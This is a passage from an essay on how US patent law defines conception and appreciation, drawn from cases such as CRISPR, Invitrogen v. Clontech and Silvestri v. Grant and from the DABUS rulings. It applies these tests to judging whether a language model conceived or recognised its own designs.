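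Conception requires less than understanding in one respect, because an inventor must know what the invention is for and how to make it but need not know why it works. Mayer wrote that an inventor's reasons for choosing an approach are irrelevant. He cited *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), in which it did not matter why an inventor had included a certain ingredient, or whether he had any reason, because he had thought of the method in definite terms.

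### When the idea has to wait for success

Sometimes nobody can have a definite idea of an invention before making it. *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991) concerned the DNA that codes for erythropoietin, a human hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. To conceive of a chemical substance, an inventor must know its structure and a workable way of making it. The people who claimed an early conception knew what the DNA should do, but not its sequence. Others tried to clone the gene with the suggested strategy and failed. The court therefore found no conception until somebody had cloned the gene.

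Lawyers call this simultaneous conception and reduction to practice. The law-journal article *The Doctrine of Simultaneous Conception and Reduction to Practice* reviews the cases and sets out arguments for abandoning the doctrine. Mayer read *Amgen* as finding no earlier conception because the idea was incomplete, not just because biology is unpredictable. AIDS research was unpredictable too, but the AZT scientists had written down everything a doctor needed. Lourie objected to judging an idea by later experiments at all. He argued that even if an invention turns out not to work, the inventor still had the idea on the earlier date.

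In *Hitzeman v. Rutter* (2001), an inventor claimed yeast that would make a certain protein and assemble it into particles. Yeast had never been known to do this, and he had no method for making it happen. The court called his idea a "bare hope" and held that conception is incomplete if an inventor needs extensive research before he can reasonably expect the claimed result. This is hard to reconcile with the AZT decision, in which the inventors' expectations did not matter. A possible explanation is that the AZT scientists knew every step a person had to take, while Hitzeman relied on the yeast for a crucial step that he could not specify.

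### The dispute over CRISPR

The longest recent argument about conception concerns CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a tool for editing genes. In the version in dispute, RNA guides a protein called Cas9 to the place where it cuts DNA. In bacteria, the guide is two pieces of RNA. In 2012, scientists led by Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier joined the two into a single guide and used it to cut DNA in a test tube. The valuable next step was to do this in eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus and include those of people, animals and plants.

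Lawyers call Doudna and Charpentier's side CVC, after the University of California, the University of Vienna and Charpentier. Their opponents are MIT, Harvard and the Broad Institute, where Feng Zhang led the work. In 2017 the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the part of the Patent Office that decides such disputes, ruled that editing eukaryotic cells was a separate invention from editing DNA with CRISPR in general. The Federal Circuit agreed in 2018. The Board then held a second interference to decide who first invented the eukaryotic version with a single guide.

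CVC's case rests on a page from a laboratory notebook. On 1 March 2012, Martin Jinek drew the two pieces of RNA, the linker between them and Cas9, and labelled the target as DNA in a mammalian cell. A colleague witnessed the page. In April, Jinek sent Doudna a form describing ways to get the components into various kinds of cell, and by 28 May he had written a plan for an experiment in human cells. CVC announced the single guide in June. Zhang learned of it on 26 June from another scientist, Luciano Marraffini, and immediately planned his own tests. By his account, the tests worked in mouse cells in July. On 5 October he submitted the results to the journal *Science*, and the Board accepted that he had reduced the invention to practice by that date.

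CVC's own experiments went badly for months. A collaborator injected the system into zebrafish embryos, and in August about one in 30 developed without eyes, as expected if the editing had worked. A member of the team warned that "we shouldn't be overexcited now", and the collaborator stopped in September. In human cells, Doudna found a result of 9 August very exciting, but her students could not repeat it. On 11 October she called their latest results disappointing, and she and Jinek agreed to test other designs of the guide RNA. On 24 October she wrote that the problem was with the RNA. Five days later a student reported success, more than three weeks after Zhang had submitted his paper. CVC could now win only by showing that it had conceived of the invention first, or that Zhang had taken the complete idea from CVC.

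The Board decided for Broad on 28 February 2022, holding that CVC had not proved an earlier conception of every element of the invention (Noonan, 2022). The Board relied heavily on the scientists' emails, reasoning that people with so many doubts and failures did not yet have a definite and permanent idea.

The Federal Circuit set this ruling aside on 12 May 2025. Judge Reyna (2025) wrote in *Regents of the University of California v. Broad Institute, Inc.* that the Board had confused conception with reduction to practice by requiring the scientists to know that their invention would work. The scientists' doubts mattered only if they led to substantive changes in the original idea. The Board should also have considered whether CVC later succeeded with routine methods it had described at the start, and whether others had succeeded using ordinary skill. Five outside laboratories, including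 Zhang's, reported success between July and December 2012.

The court sent the question of who had conceived first back to the Board. It also upheld the Board's finding that, in this unpredictable field, CVC's patent applications of May and October 2012 contained too little instruction to show that the team possessed a system that worked in eukaryotic cells.

### The Board's reasons in 2026

On 26 March 2026 the Board favoured Broad again. In *Decision on Priority*, Judge Katz (2026) ruled against CVC on each question that the court had told the Board to consider. She found that an ordinary researcher with a PhD would have needed further instructions or extensive research to make the system work. CVC's witnesses had called the remaining steps straightforward, but one had also said that Zhang had the expertise, and another had named three laboratories as especially well equipped for the job.

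CVC argued that four outside laboratories, besides Zhang's, had simply reused methods from older gene-editing tools. Katz looked for those methods in the laboratories' CRISPR publications and did not find them. Two of the publications cited the groups' earlier work only to discuss drawbacks of the older tools, and the other two did not cite it. Some laboratories had also changed the guide. One group's version had two more loops at one end than the guide CVC had used in the test tube. CVC replied that another group had succeeded with the original guide, which suggests that the extra loops helped but were not necessary. Katz accepted that more than one way may have worked, but she thought that even these expert groups had done some research of their own.

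CVC's best argument rested on its successful experiment in October, which used the same DNA for the guide RNA that Jinek had designed by 28 May. The only change to the DNA for Cas9 was that it had been adapted for human cells, which CVC said its scientists had also considered in May. Katz answered that the scientists had also been trying other versions of both and were still discussing in October which to use. She concluded that they had described isolated methods and ingredients, not a complete method. She also thought that a complete plan would not have needed seven months of diligent work.

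The point about seven months is weak, because Reyna had said that experimentation does not by itself show that an idea was incomplete. Her point about the alternatives is better. If a plan contains the right ingredients but leaves open how to combine them, someone still has to search for the combination. But a scientist whose first design fails because of a clumsy injection may try several others before returning to it, and the first design was still a definite idea. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether the failures came from the design or its execution.

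Because the invention was a system able to cut or edit DNA in a eukaryotic cell, Katz also counted anything that affected this ability as part of the idea, even if the patent claims did not mention it. In *The Decision on Priority*, Noonan criticises this reasoning and accuses the Board of focusing on details and missing the main point. He points out that Zhang's laboratory also failed repeatedly before Marraffini told Zhang about the single guide, which was the one thing all the successful laboratories had in common. He thinks the Board has in effect accepted that nobody could fully conceive of the invention in cells this complex until it had worked, an argument that Broad made more directly in the first interference, according to Noonan (2026).

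CVC's claim that Zhang had taken the invention from it failed for the same reason as its claim to priority. The Board reasoned that nobody can pass on a complete idea before having one. The formal ruling, *Judgment* (Katz, 2026), refused CVC's claims in 14 patent applications. Noonan expected an appeal. In late April, the law firm WSGR wrote in *PTAB Again Rules in Favor of Broad in CRISPR-Cas9 Patent Dispute* (2026) that settling who owns the rights could take several more years, partly because separate interferences involving the companies ToolGen and Sigma-Aldrich were still on hold.

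### What other people's success can show

Sherkow (2025), in *A "Bare Hope of A Result"*, argues that the Federal Circuit confused conception, which concerns what was in an inventor's mind, with reduction to practice, which concerns what somebody did. This is the same mistake the court accused the Board of making. In his view, other laboratories' success in editing eukaryotic cells with routine methods is evidence about biology, but not about what Jinek was thinking when he drew in his notebook.

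He does allow that other people's results can sometimes help show whether an inventor had conceived of an idea. If the inventor expects the idea to work and others then make it work, there is good reason to think the inventor had conceived of it. If the inventor and everybody else doubt it, there is good reason to think nobody had yet conceived of it. But when the inventor doubts the idea and others succeed with it, their success is weak evidence of the inventor's state of mind. Shapiro, in *Federal Circuit CRISPR Patent Remand Ignites 'Conception' Debate*, quotes him putting it more bluntly: "maybe others invented your invention." In the same article, Noonan defends the court because he thinks the other laboratories' successes help to show whether CVC's public talk in June was the key to the technology, and when its conception was complete.

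The court starts from the requirement that an idea be complete enough for a skilled person to carry out. Reyna pointed out that courts already counted other people's failures as evidence, as in *Amgen*, and said that success with routine methods was relevant too. This seems right, within limits. The notebook page is evidence of what Jinek had in mind, and what other laboratories did with the same idea is evidence of how much work remained. Their success cannot supply an idea he lacked, but it can show that the idea he had written down was nearly complete. It is weaker evidence if they added important ideas of their own, which is why Katz and CVC argued over the loops in the guide RNA.

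Sherkow also sees a contradiction with the court's 2018 ruling that CVC's scientists had no reasonable expectation of success in eukaryotic cells. He doubts that they could have lacked that expectation and still had a definite idea of how to edit such cells. By the standard in the AZT case they could, since an inventor may have an exact plan but little confidence that it will work. *Hitzeman* weakens this answer, because there the court did ask what the inventor could reasonably expect. Reyna distinguished *Hitzeman* on the ground that its inventor had claimed the result of a biological process, while the CRISPR claims describe a system that functions in a certain kind of cell. Sherkow calls this distinction untenable, and it is certainly narrow, since a system that functions in a cell produces a particular result there.

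### Applying the test to a model

No court would apply this test to a model, because US law allows only people to be inventors, but an investigator could borrow it. Suppose a language model designs the bracket for the pump. The investigator needs whatever the model wrote before the design existed, from a log that nobody could have altered afterwards. If the model wrote "find a light shape that holds the pump", it had only a goal. "Vary the shape and keep whatever bends least" is a research plan, and a fair description of what the optimiser does. The model described a particular solution, tied to a use, if it wrote that the bracket should have a rib of a stated size under the upper bolt, to stop the arm bending under the pump's weight, and should be stainless steel because of the salt water.

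The investigator can then give the plan to an engineer who has not seen the finished bracket. If she has to try hundreds of shapes before one works, the plan left most of the problem unsolved. The engineer's skill also matters. In the CRISPR case, the Board discounted the success of unusually capable laboratories, and a brilliant engineer might likewise design a good bracket from the goal alone. So it would be sensible to give some engineers the plan and others of similar ability only the goal, and see how much the plan helps.

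The last step is to compare the plan with the finished design. Making the rib a little thicker after a stress calculation is ordinary engineering, but replacing the whole bracket with a shelf means the original idea was not the one that worked. Under Reyna's distinction between doubts and changes, a model's warning that its design may fail does not count against the plan if the model then builds the design as planned. If a model writes 50 detailed plans and a simulator picks one, each plan may be definite, but the choice between them is still the result of a search.

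The analogy fails if the plan only restates the prompt. A user might ask for a stainless steel bracket with a rib under the upper bolt, and the model might begin by writing that it will make exactly that. The plan is specific, an engineer could follow it and nothing later changes it, but the idea was the user's. The AZT trial plan, which told doctors to monitor T-cells, raised a similar problem. Novopharm said that NIH scientists had helped to write it and might have supplied an earlier draft, and Mayer agreed that this could weaken it as evidence of what the company's own scientists had in mind. An investigator should likewise remove from a model's plan everything that the user, the attached files or earlier feedback had already supplied, and judge only what is left.

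What came from training is harder to remove. A model that remembers a bracket from an engineering manual may have a definite idea of it, as a person might. Patent law deals with copying mainly through a separate rule that an invention must be new. An investigator needs a similar check, such as a search for close matches in published designs, or a job with a requirement that no standard bracket meets.

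For some outputs there may be no earlier plan to find. A model asked for a molecule that blocks a certain protein is told what the molecule should do, but by the standard in *Amgen* it has not conceived of one until it has a structure. If the structure is the first thing it produces, the idea comes no earlier than the output. Mathematicians already knew what a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture would have to do, so a note from Claude Fable 5 saying that it wanted one would not have shown a definite idea. A note setting out the starting point of Tao's explanation would have been much closer to one, especially if only routine algebra remained.

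The word "permanent" also has to be applied carefully, because a human inventor can keep an idea for months, while a model may keep one only for the length of a conversation. The plan therefore has to come from the run that produced the output, not from a fresh copy of the model questioned afterwards.

The lack of a written plan is only weak evidence that a model had no plan. Claude seems to have planned its rhyme on "rabbit" without writing anything down first. People, too, sometimes make a thing by accident and see only afterwards what it is good for, and patent law treats such cases as a question of appreciation.

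## Testing for recognition afterwards: appreciation in patent law

Someone who makes a new thing by accident has no earlier plan to show a court. US patent law can still treat them as the inventor, but only from the moment they recognise what they have made, which lawyers call appreciation. When patents went to the first person to invent, judges sometimes had to use twenty-year-old notebooks to work out when a scientist had first noticed something. If one of a model's hundred outputs turns out to work, we can similarly ask whether the model recognised what it had made, and when.

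Judge Rich set out the rule in *Silvestri v. Grant* (1974), a decision of the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, the Federal Circuit's predecessor. He wrote that an "accidental and unappreciated duplication of an invention" does not take the patent away from someone who later became the first to recognise the invention. He traced the principle to a Supreme Court decision of 1923. The rule seems fair if a patent is a reward for telling the public something new, because people who don't know what they have made cannot tell the public about it.

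### A hundred mutants

A good example is the Federal Circuit's *Invitrogen Corporation v. Clontech Laboratories, Inc.* (2005). It concerns reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that makes a DNA copy of a strand of RNA (DNA polymerase activity) and also destroys the RNA (RNase H activity). An enzyme that copied the RNA without destroying it would be useful for cloning DNA, because scientists could use the same RNA again. Invitrogen made one on 27 January 1987 and later patented it.

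Two scientists at Columbia University, Stephen Goff and Naoko Tanese, already had two such enzymes in their laboratory. They were studying a mouse virus by making random changes to its gene for reverse transcriptase, and in 1984 Tanese prepared about 100 mutants. Two of these, H7 and H8, produced enzymes that could copy RNA but not destroy it, though nobody had shown this at the time. Tanese tested for RNase H activity late that year, but the bacteria that produced the mutant enzymes also make their own RNase H, which masked the result. She and Goff could have purified each mutant enzyme first, but Goff thought this would take too long for so many mutants, so they began to develop a better test.

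In 1986, Goff sequenced several of the mutant genes, including H7 and H8. By late that year he had begun to suspect that these two mutants lacked RNase H activity. The new test was ready in March 1987 and had confirmed this by 7 March. Invitrogen had made its own enzyme less than six weeks earlier.

In 1996, Invitrogen sued a competitor, Clontech, for infringing its patents. Clontech replied that the patents were invalid because Goff had invented the enzyme first. The trial court held that Goff had conceived of it in December 1984, when he produced H7 and H8, or at the latest in January 1986, when he sequenced them. Invitrogen lost 221 patent claims as a result and appealed.

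The Federal Circuit vacated the ruling, which means that it cancelled it and sent the case back for further proceedings. Judge Gajarsa found no sign that Goff had set out to make an enzyme without RNase H activity. His laboratory was studying what the mutations did to the virus, and nobody yet knew whether an enzyme could have one activity without the other. When a lawyer asked Goff when he had decided to make such a mutant, he answered that "it wasn't that we wanted one." (In the same answer he said "the belief was that we had them", which sounds better for Clontech, but he did not say when he came to believe it.)

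The January 1986 date failed for a different reason. Clontech had no evidence that a scientist in 1986 could tell what an enzyme would do from its gene sequence alone. The sequences became much more informative in March 1987, when the researchers could match them with the results of the new test, as Donald Zuhn notes in a summary of the case.

### Belief and evidence

Gajarsa drew a two-part test from older cases. Clontech had to prove that Goff believed, before Invitrogen's date, that H7 and H8 lacked RNase H activity. It also had to prove that the results he had would have shown this to a skilled person at the time. Goff's belief had to be connected to those results, so he must have looked at them and understood what they meant.

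The second part is a form of corroboration. It matters because an inventor who has seen a rival's patent has a reason to say that he noticed the same thing years earlier, and he may also misremember.

In *Heard v. Burton* (1964), the maker never had the necessary belief. Llewellyn Heard, a researcher at Standard Oil of Indiana, was looking for better catalysts to turn low-octane fuel into high-octane petrol. Known catalysts were platinum on a support of alumina, an oxide of aluminium that exists in several crystal forms. In 1949, while following a known recipe, Heard accidentally made a support that contained a new form, later named eta-alumina. The catalyst worked well, and someone at the company described one of his 1950 batches as among the most active it had ever prepared. Staff analysed the 1950 catalyst's surface area, pores and chemical content, but nobody noticed that the alumina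 was different. After a few runs, the 1949 catalyst was stored in a locked cage with the spent ones.

In April 1952, a rival group applied for a patent on the use of eta-alumina. Standard Oil X-rayed the 1949 sample in 1954 and found eta-alumina in it. The company argued that Heard had lacked only the name. Judge Rich agreed that the name was irrelevant, but Heard had not recognised that he had any new form of alumina, so he lost. He knew that his catalyst worked, and he had a method for making it. A maker can therefore know that a thing works and be able to make more of it without appreciating the invention.

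In *Langer v. Kaufman* (1972), Langer had made a new crystalline catalyst and, unlike Heard, had taken X-ray photographs that contained the proof. He took them two years before the critical date, but his co-inventor identified the new compound in them only roughly eleven years after that date. Langer lost because, as the Federal Circuit recounts, nothing showed that anyone had looked at the photographs in time or understood them. They were good evidence of what he had made, but they could not corroborate a belief that nobody seems to have held at the time. The same would be true of a computer file of corrosion scores that no part of a design system ever opens.

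The inventors in *Silvestri* satisfied both parts. Herbert Silvestri and David Johnson worked at the drug company Bristol-Myers on ampicillin, an antibiotic that did not keep well in its existing form. In 1962 their new process produced a drier crystalline form that lasted longer. A rival team led by Norman Grant applied for a patent on the same form on 26 December 1962. Bristol-Myers did not file its own application until November 1964, after its lawyer saw Grant's patent and looked for evidence that the company had made the form first.

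This looked much like recognition after the event, and the Patent Office's board treated it as such. But the lawyer had found good records. On 7 April 1962 an employee had compared the infrared spectrum of one batch with the standard one and written "2nd crystalline form" in his notebook. On a card for another batch, someone had asked whether it was a second crystal form or just less crystalline. In July somebody identified two more batches as "Form two". The head of product development told Johnson in a memo that the nearly water-free batches were stable. On 5 November the company asked the US Food and Drug Administration for rules that would let it market the new form.

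The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals reversed the board. Rich thought that the request to the regulator removed any reasonable doubt left by the notes, since a company would hardly try to market a new form of a drug without knowing it had one. In a separate opinion, Judge Miller discussed a weakness in the records. Bristol-Myers had also made a third form of ampicillin that year, and in several of the notes staff had recorded only that a batch differed from the first form. Miller was satisfied by a spectrum labelled "Form III", which dated from late November or December but before Grant's application, because staff who had recognised a third form by then must already have recognised a second.

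Clontech's evidence about Goff was much thinner. It cited notebook entries from December 1984 and May 1985 as signs that Goff was concentrating on H7 and H8, but each entry listed several mutants. It also cited experiments from January 1987 in which a colleague named Roth had added RNase H to batches containing the H7 enzyme, and argued that Roth would have done this only if H7 had no RNase H activity of its own. Clontech offered no expert to support this inference, and Goff testified that Roth was studying a different property. Even if the inference was correct, there was no evidence that Goff had drawn it.

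Goff's own suspicions helped Clontech more. He testified that there had been "hints" during the failed tests and that he had developed a feel for the likely result. He dated his suspicion about H8 to about the end of 1986, a few weeks before Invitrogen made its enzyme. The Federal Circuit thought a reasonable fact-finder might conclude that evidence from before March 1987 corroborated these suspicions, so it refused to rule for Invitrogen either. It left open whether Goff had appreciated the enzymes before 27 January 1987 or only in March.

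### Why later tests cannot move the date

Courts call backdating an invention *nunc pro tunc* conception, from the Latin for "now for then". If a scientist proves in March that a tube contains a certain enzyme, and nothing in the tube has changed since January, he has proved that the enzyme was there in January but not that anybody knew it then. The trial court confused the two when it chose December 1984 as the date.

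A party may use later tests to show what somebody made, but not to show that the maker recognised it at the time. The USPTO's *2138 Pre-AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(g)* (2024), a chapter of the US Patent Office's manual that now applies mainly to older patents, quotes this rule from *Cooper v. Goldfarb* (1998). In *Silvestri*, for example, an expert testified years afterwards that the 1962 batches had the same infrared spectrum as the drug in the patent application. Rich accepted this as proof that Bristol-Myers had made the new form, and looked to the 1962 notes for proof that its staff had known this.

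### What the maker has to recognise

The maker must recognise the features that define the invention, but need not describe them in the words a patent lawyer would later use. Grant's patent described the new ampicillin as substantially free of chemically bound water. Nobody at Bristol-Myers had established that in those terms, and the company's water test could not distinguish bound water from other moisture. Rich held that it was enough that the staff could identify the new form by its spectrum and low water content.

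The maker does not have to recognise that the invention deserves a patent. The Federal Circuit's *Dow Chemical Co v. Astro-Valcour* (2001) concerned plastic foam that Astro-Valcour (AVI) had made in March and August 1984 by following an older US patent that belonged to a Japanese company. AVI used isobutane gas to expand the plastic and an additive to keep the foam stable. It had bought a licence to that patent, so it presumably thought it was using someone else's invention. Chung Park, a scientist at Dow, had the same idea in late August and made his foam in September. Dow patented it and later sued AVI.

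The court held that AVI was the earlier inventor even if it had not known that it was an inventor, and Dow lost the patent claims in dispute. Unlike Heard, who believed that his new alumina was the ordinary kind, AVI knew what it had made, because an employee had ordered and installed the tank of isobutane and others had watched the foam come out.

It is harder to say how much an inventor must recognise about an invention's usefulness. According to the USPTO, an inventor must know of some use before an invention counts as reduced to practice, and if it takes a test to establish that use, somebody must have recognised that the test succeeded. In *Estee Lauder v. L'Oreal* (1997), a company had completed successful tests before the critical date but lost because nobody recognised the success until later. The use can be quite general, however, and if the patent doesn't specify one, any substantial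 use will do. In *Silvestri*, the court thought it obvious that a drier form of an antibiotic would still be an antibiotic. It added that the drier form had killed bacteria in storage tests, which confirmed this, although nobody had run the tests for that reason.

An inventor can therefore appreciate an invention without knowing what makes it valuable. The Federal Circuit defined the enzyme in *Invitrogen* by what it did and did not do to RNA. If Goff had known in 1986 that H7 behaved this way, he would have recognised every feature on the court's list, even if it had never occurred to him that the enzyme would be good for cloning. Appreciation is good evidence that a maker knew what a thing was, but it is evidence that the maker knew what the thing was for only when the recognised features are themselves effects that somebody wants.

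The decisions are less clear about whether the maker must know which feature produces the improvement. In *Heard*, the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals agreed with the rival group that Heard would have had to know three things: that his support was better than the ordinary one, that it contained a different crystal form, and that this form caused the improvement. When Rich restated the standard in *Silvestri* ten years later, he required only recognition of the new form and treated its better storage as something that came with it. The Patent Office's manual also cites a 1972 case, *Parker v. Frilette*, for the rule that an inventor need not understand precisely why an invention works. There is good reason to use the stricter *Heard* standard when testing whether a maker understood a purpose, because telling the features that serve a purpose from those that don't is a large part of understanding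 it.

### How certain the maker must be

The appreciation requirement is consistent with the AZT case, in which the inventors did not have to know, or even believe, that their drug would work. The AZT scientists knew exactly which compound they meant to give, to whom and at what dose, and were unsure only about the result, whereas Goff had the enzymes in his laboratory and did not know what they were. A person can have a definite idea of a treatment that may fail, but it is hard to see how anyone could have a definite idea of an enzyme while mistaking it for an ordinary mutant.

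Inventors may be somewhat unsure even about what they have made. One of the notes that helped Bristol-Myers was a pair of questions, and the Federal Circuit would let a fact-finder consider Goff's suspicions. The strict requirements apply to the proof. Clontech needed clear and convincing evidence that Goff had held his belief in time, and Silvestri had to prove his case beyond a reasonable doubt because he had filed after Grant's patent came out. So a tentative belief can count if strong evidence shows that someone held it, but a confident claim made years later carries little weight without records.

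### Applying the test to a model's candidates

Suppose the pump stands by the sea. An engineer asks a language model for a bracket, and it returns 100 designs without first writing a plan. She has them all made and leaves them in salt spray for three months. Only number 37 survives, because a small hole under the upper bolt lets the water drain away. The model has produced a good bracket, just as Tanese had produced two valuable mutants by the end of 1984. The engineer wants to know whether the model recognised number 37 as the good one.

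If the model ranked the designs before the results came in and put number 37 first, that is some evidence. A random ranking would put it first once in 100 times. The engineer could also repeat the exercise with ten different jobs, each with 100 designs of which one works. Random rankings would put the right design first in three or more of the ten jobs only about once in 9,000 attempts. But a good ranking may come from a crude rule, such as preferring the bracket with the most steel. Like Heard, a model using this rule could pick out something that worked without noticing what was special about it.

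A reason written at the same time is better evidence. If the model wrote that number 37 would last longest because the hole would stop salt water from collecting around the bolt, it identified the right feature and connected it with the effect the engineer wanted. The note could be tentative and still count, but it has to single out the design. If the model wrote "may resist corrosion" beside 42 of the 100 brackets, the remark would be about as useful as the notebook entries that only listed H7 and H8 among other mutants.

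The evidence is stronger still if the model acted on its reason. It might have added drain holes to the other designs, asked the engineer to inspect that bolt first, or spent the rest of its budget on variants of number 37. These actions would be evidence of recognition, as Bristol-Myers's request to the drug regulator was. If the model praised the drain hole but left it out of every later design, its behavior would be closer to locking the catalyst in a cage.

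For the second part of the legal test, the engineer could give a colleague the drawings and calculations that the model had, without its ranking or explanation, and ask whether they show that the hole would help. If they do, the model's belief had a proper basis. If the colleague says that nobody could have known this without a salt test, a court would probably regard the model's choice as a guess. Courts have to judge a single episode from old records, but an investigator can also run the ten jobs. A model that keeps being right for the reasons it gives is probably not guessing, even if the colleague cannot see how it does this.

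If the model first mentions the drain hole after the engineer has told it that number 37 survived, its explanation may be correct, but it does not show that the model recognised the design when it ranked the 100 brackets, because the model may have worked backwards from the result. The engineer therefore needs a record of when each message was sent and when the model first had access to the test data. To test recognition after the results arrive, the engineer can give the model the raw measurements without saying which bracket did best. If the model then finds number 37 and explains the result, it has recognised the design at that point, as Goff had by 7 March 1987, and its recognition should not be dated any earlier.

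The recognition must also belong to the model. In *Genentech v. Chiron* (2000), as the USPTO describes it, an inventor hired someone to check yeast samples for a certain protein. The tester noticed that the protein promoted growth, which was the invention's purpose, but did not tell the inventor. The court did not credit the inventor with this discovery because the inventor had not sent the samples for that kind of test. Inventors can benefit from someone else's recognition only if they had already conceived of the invention, expected it to work for its intended purpose, and submitted it for testing for that purpose.

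The same conditions are useful when a model works with a simulator and an engineer. If the model proposed number 37 for its drainage and asked for a salt test, it deserves credit for the idea even though the engineer saw the bracket survive. If the model proposed the hole only to save weight, the engineer was the one who recognized the drainage benefit when she noticed the dry bolt three months later.

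## How patent law treats inventions made with AI

When a model proposes a design and a person sees its value, patent law can credit the person but not the model. Courts in the United States and Britain have ruled that an inventor must be human. They based their rulings on statutes and did not examine what the machine understood, so the rulings are not evidence that machines lack understanding.

### The DABUS applications

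Stephen Thaler, a technologist, built a neural-network system he calls the Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience (DABUS) and applied for patents on two of its outputs. Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022) describes the outputs as a light beacon that flashes in a new way to attract attention and a drinks container based on fractal geometry. Thaler named DABUS as the only inventor of both and said that neither he nor anyone else qualified.

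In his petition to the US Supreme Court, quoted by Fed Circuit Blog, Thaler stated that DABUS had conceived of both inventions and then recognised their usefulness without specific human guidance. He was claiming conception followed by appreciation, and a good log could support that claim, for example by showing that DABUS had connected the flashing pattern with attracting attention before Thaler did. He called the claim undisputed, but the Patent Office had no need to dispute it because it had rejected the applications solely on the ground that the named inventor was a machine.

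Thaler claimed on his website that DABUS "has an emotional appreciation for what it conceives," because an idea in DABUS sets off a series of memories and a rush of simulated neurotransmitters, which he regards as equivalent to feelings. In patent law, appreciation means recognition, so a simulated rush of feeling about the beacon would not show that DABUS knew what the beacon was for.

Apper (2021), in *The Folly of Artificial Intelligence as Inventor*, attacked these claims. Mitchell Apper, an engineer and patent practitioner with no stake in the case, filed an amicus brief, an outsider's argument to the court. He argued that to conceive an invention, one must have a mind, form the idea oneself, be able to explain it and recognise the problem it solves. In his view, DABUS could do none of this, and the credit for its products belonged to whoever had designed it. He also objected to treating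 a machine as intelligent just because its product looks like a human inventor's. That objection is sound, and the bent-wire antenna that flew on NASA's satellites illustrates it well.

Other parts of the brief are out of date. Apper contrasted DABUS with an imaginary general system that could converse freely on many subjects and reason logically about what it had learned, and he called such a system science fiction. Language models now do both, so his argument that AI is too narrow to conceive anything doesn't apply to them. His requirements are still reasonable things to test.

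Apper complained that the trial judge had ruled only on the formal question of whether the law allows a machine to be an inventor. He asked the appeal court to also decide whether any existing AI was capable of inventing.

### What the courts decided

In *Thaler v. Vidal*, on 5 August 2022, the Federal Circuit answered only the formal question, holding that the Patent Act requires a human inventor because it defines an inventor as an "individual". Patently-O's *I Am Individual* (2022) points out that this definition dates only from 2011. The Act doesn't define "individual". Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries August 10, 2022* (2022) reports that the court relied on the Supreme Court's view that the noun ordinarily means a human being, on dictionaries and on its own precedents, and found no sign that Congress had meant anything else. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal.

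By this reasoning, neither the bracket optimiser nor a machine that understood its invention perfectly could be an inventor. Corporations cannot be inventors either, even though they may employ dozens of people who understand the invention. The USPTO drew the same conclusion in its February 2024 *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, writing that the Thaler decisions were "not a recognition of any limits on the current or future state of AI". It accepted that an AI system may do things that would make a human an inventor.

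The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2023. British law defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, and the court held that this must be a natural person. Blaszczyk, who thinks the courts got it right, notes in *Impossibility of Artificial Inventors* that the British ruling also rested on narrow grounds of statutory interpretation. Thaler had told the British patent office that DABUS alone had conceived the inventions, and the court did not need to decide whether this was true.

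The European Patent Office also requires an inventor to be a natural person. A spokeswoman described an inventor as someone who contributes by "devising an idea or a plan in the mind", according to ITPro's *"Outdated" AI patent authorship law must be changed, say academics*. But *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (Shchetynin, Usta and Khan, 2026) explains that the office does not check whether the person named as inventor devised anything. India also requires a human inventor, according to *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* (Singh, Sareen and Joshi, 2026). An Australian court accepted AI as an inventor in July 2021, but Blaszczyk now lists Australia among the countries that rule it out. South Africa, which registers patents without examining them closely, is more flexible.

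### Two sets of guidance in the United States

*Thaler v. Vidal* left open how much a person must contribute when an AI system does part of the work. In its 2024 guidance, the USPTO borrowed a test for joint inventors from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998). The test requires each person to contribute significantly to the invention, to make a contribution that is not trivial relative to the whole, and to do more than explain what is already well known. Someone working alone with an AI system had to pass this test for every claim in the patent.

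The person also had to recognise and appreciate the invention, as WilmerHale's *USPTO Issues Guidance for AI Assisted Inventions* (2024) explains. But someone who only recognised an AI system's output as an invention was not necessarily an inventor, particularly if the output's properties and usefulness were apparent. *Silvestri*, in which recognition turned an accident into an invention, differs because the Bristol-Myers staff who recognised the new ampicillin worked for the company that had made it, whereas here a machine makes the thing and a person recognises it.

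A person could still qualify in other ways. One was to write a prompt for a specific problem to draw out a particular solution (Gin and Borella, 2024). Another was to design, build or train the AI system for that purpose, according to Jones Day's *USPTO Issues New Guidance for Inventions Assisted by AI* (2024). Owning the system did not by itself qualify a person.

The Patent Office withdrew its earlier guidance in November 2025. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explained that the *Pannu* test applies only between people. A person who works alone with an AI system has no possible co-inventor, so the only question is whether that person conceived the invention in the ordinary sense. AI systems count as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases. Rich and Borella (2025) point out that the administration had changed between the two documents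 but the law had not.

The Patent Office's argument does not depend on AI systems lacking understanding, even though the word "tool" suggests that they do. The Office accepts that AI systems can "generate ideas", and it relies on an old rule that inventors may use other people's ideas and help without sharing the credit. The Supreme Court applied that rule in 1853 to Samuel Morse, who had consulted experts in the relevant science. Those experts understood the subject very well but were not inventors of the telegraph.

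For plants, the new guidance keeps a version of the rule about recognition. To patent a new variety, a person must have contributed to creating it, noticed that it was unique, and reproduced it.

Courts are free to disagree with the Patent Office. In mid-November 2026, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported that no judge had yet ruled on the tool approach, according to an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody (*AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單*, 2026). The firm expects defendants in patent cases to argue more often that an invention had no human inventor.

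### A compound and the chemist who recognised it

Suppose a chemist asks a language model for a drug against a certain antibiotic-resistant bacterium and gives it no other guidance. The model replies with the structure of a new compound, a way to make it and an explanation of why it should cure skin infections. The chemist sees at once that the idea is promising, makes the compound and finds that it works.

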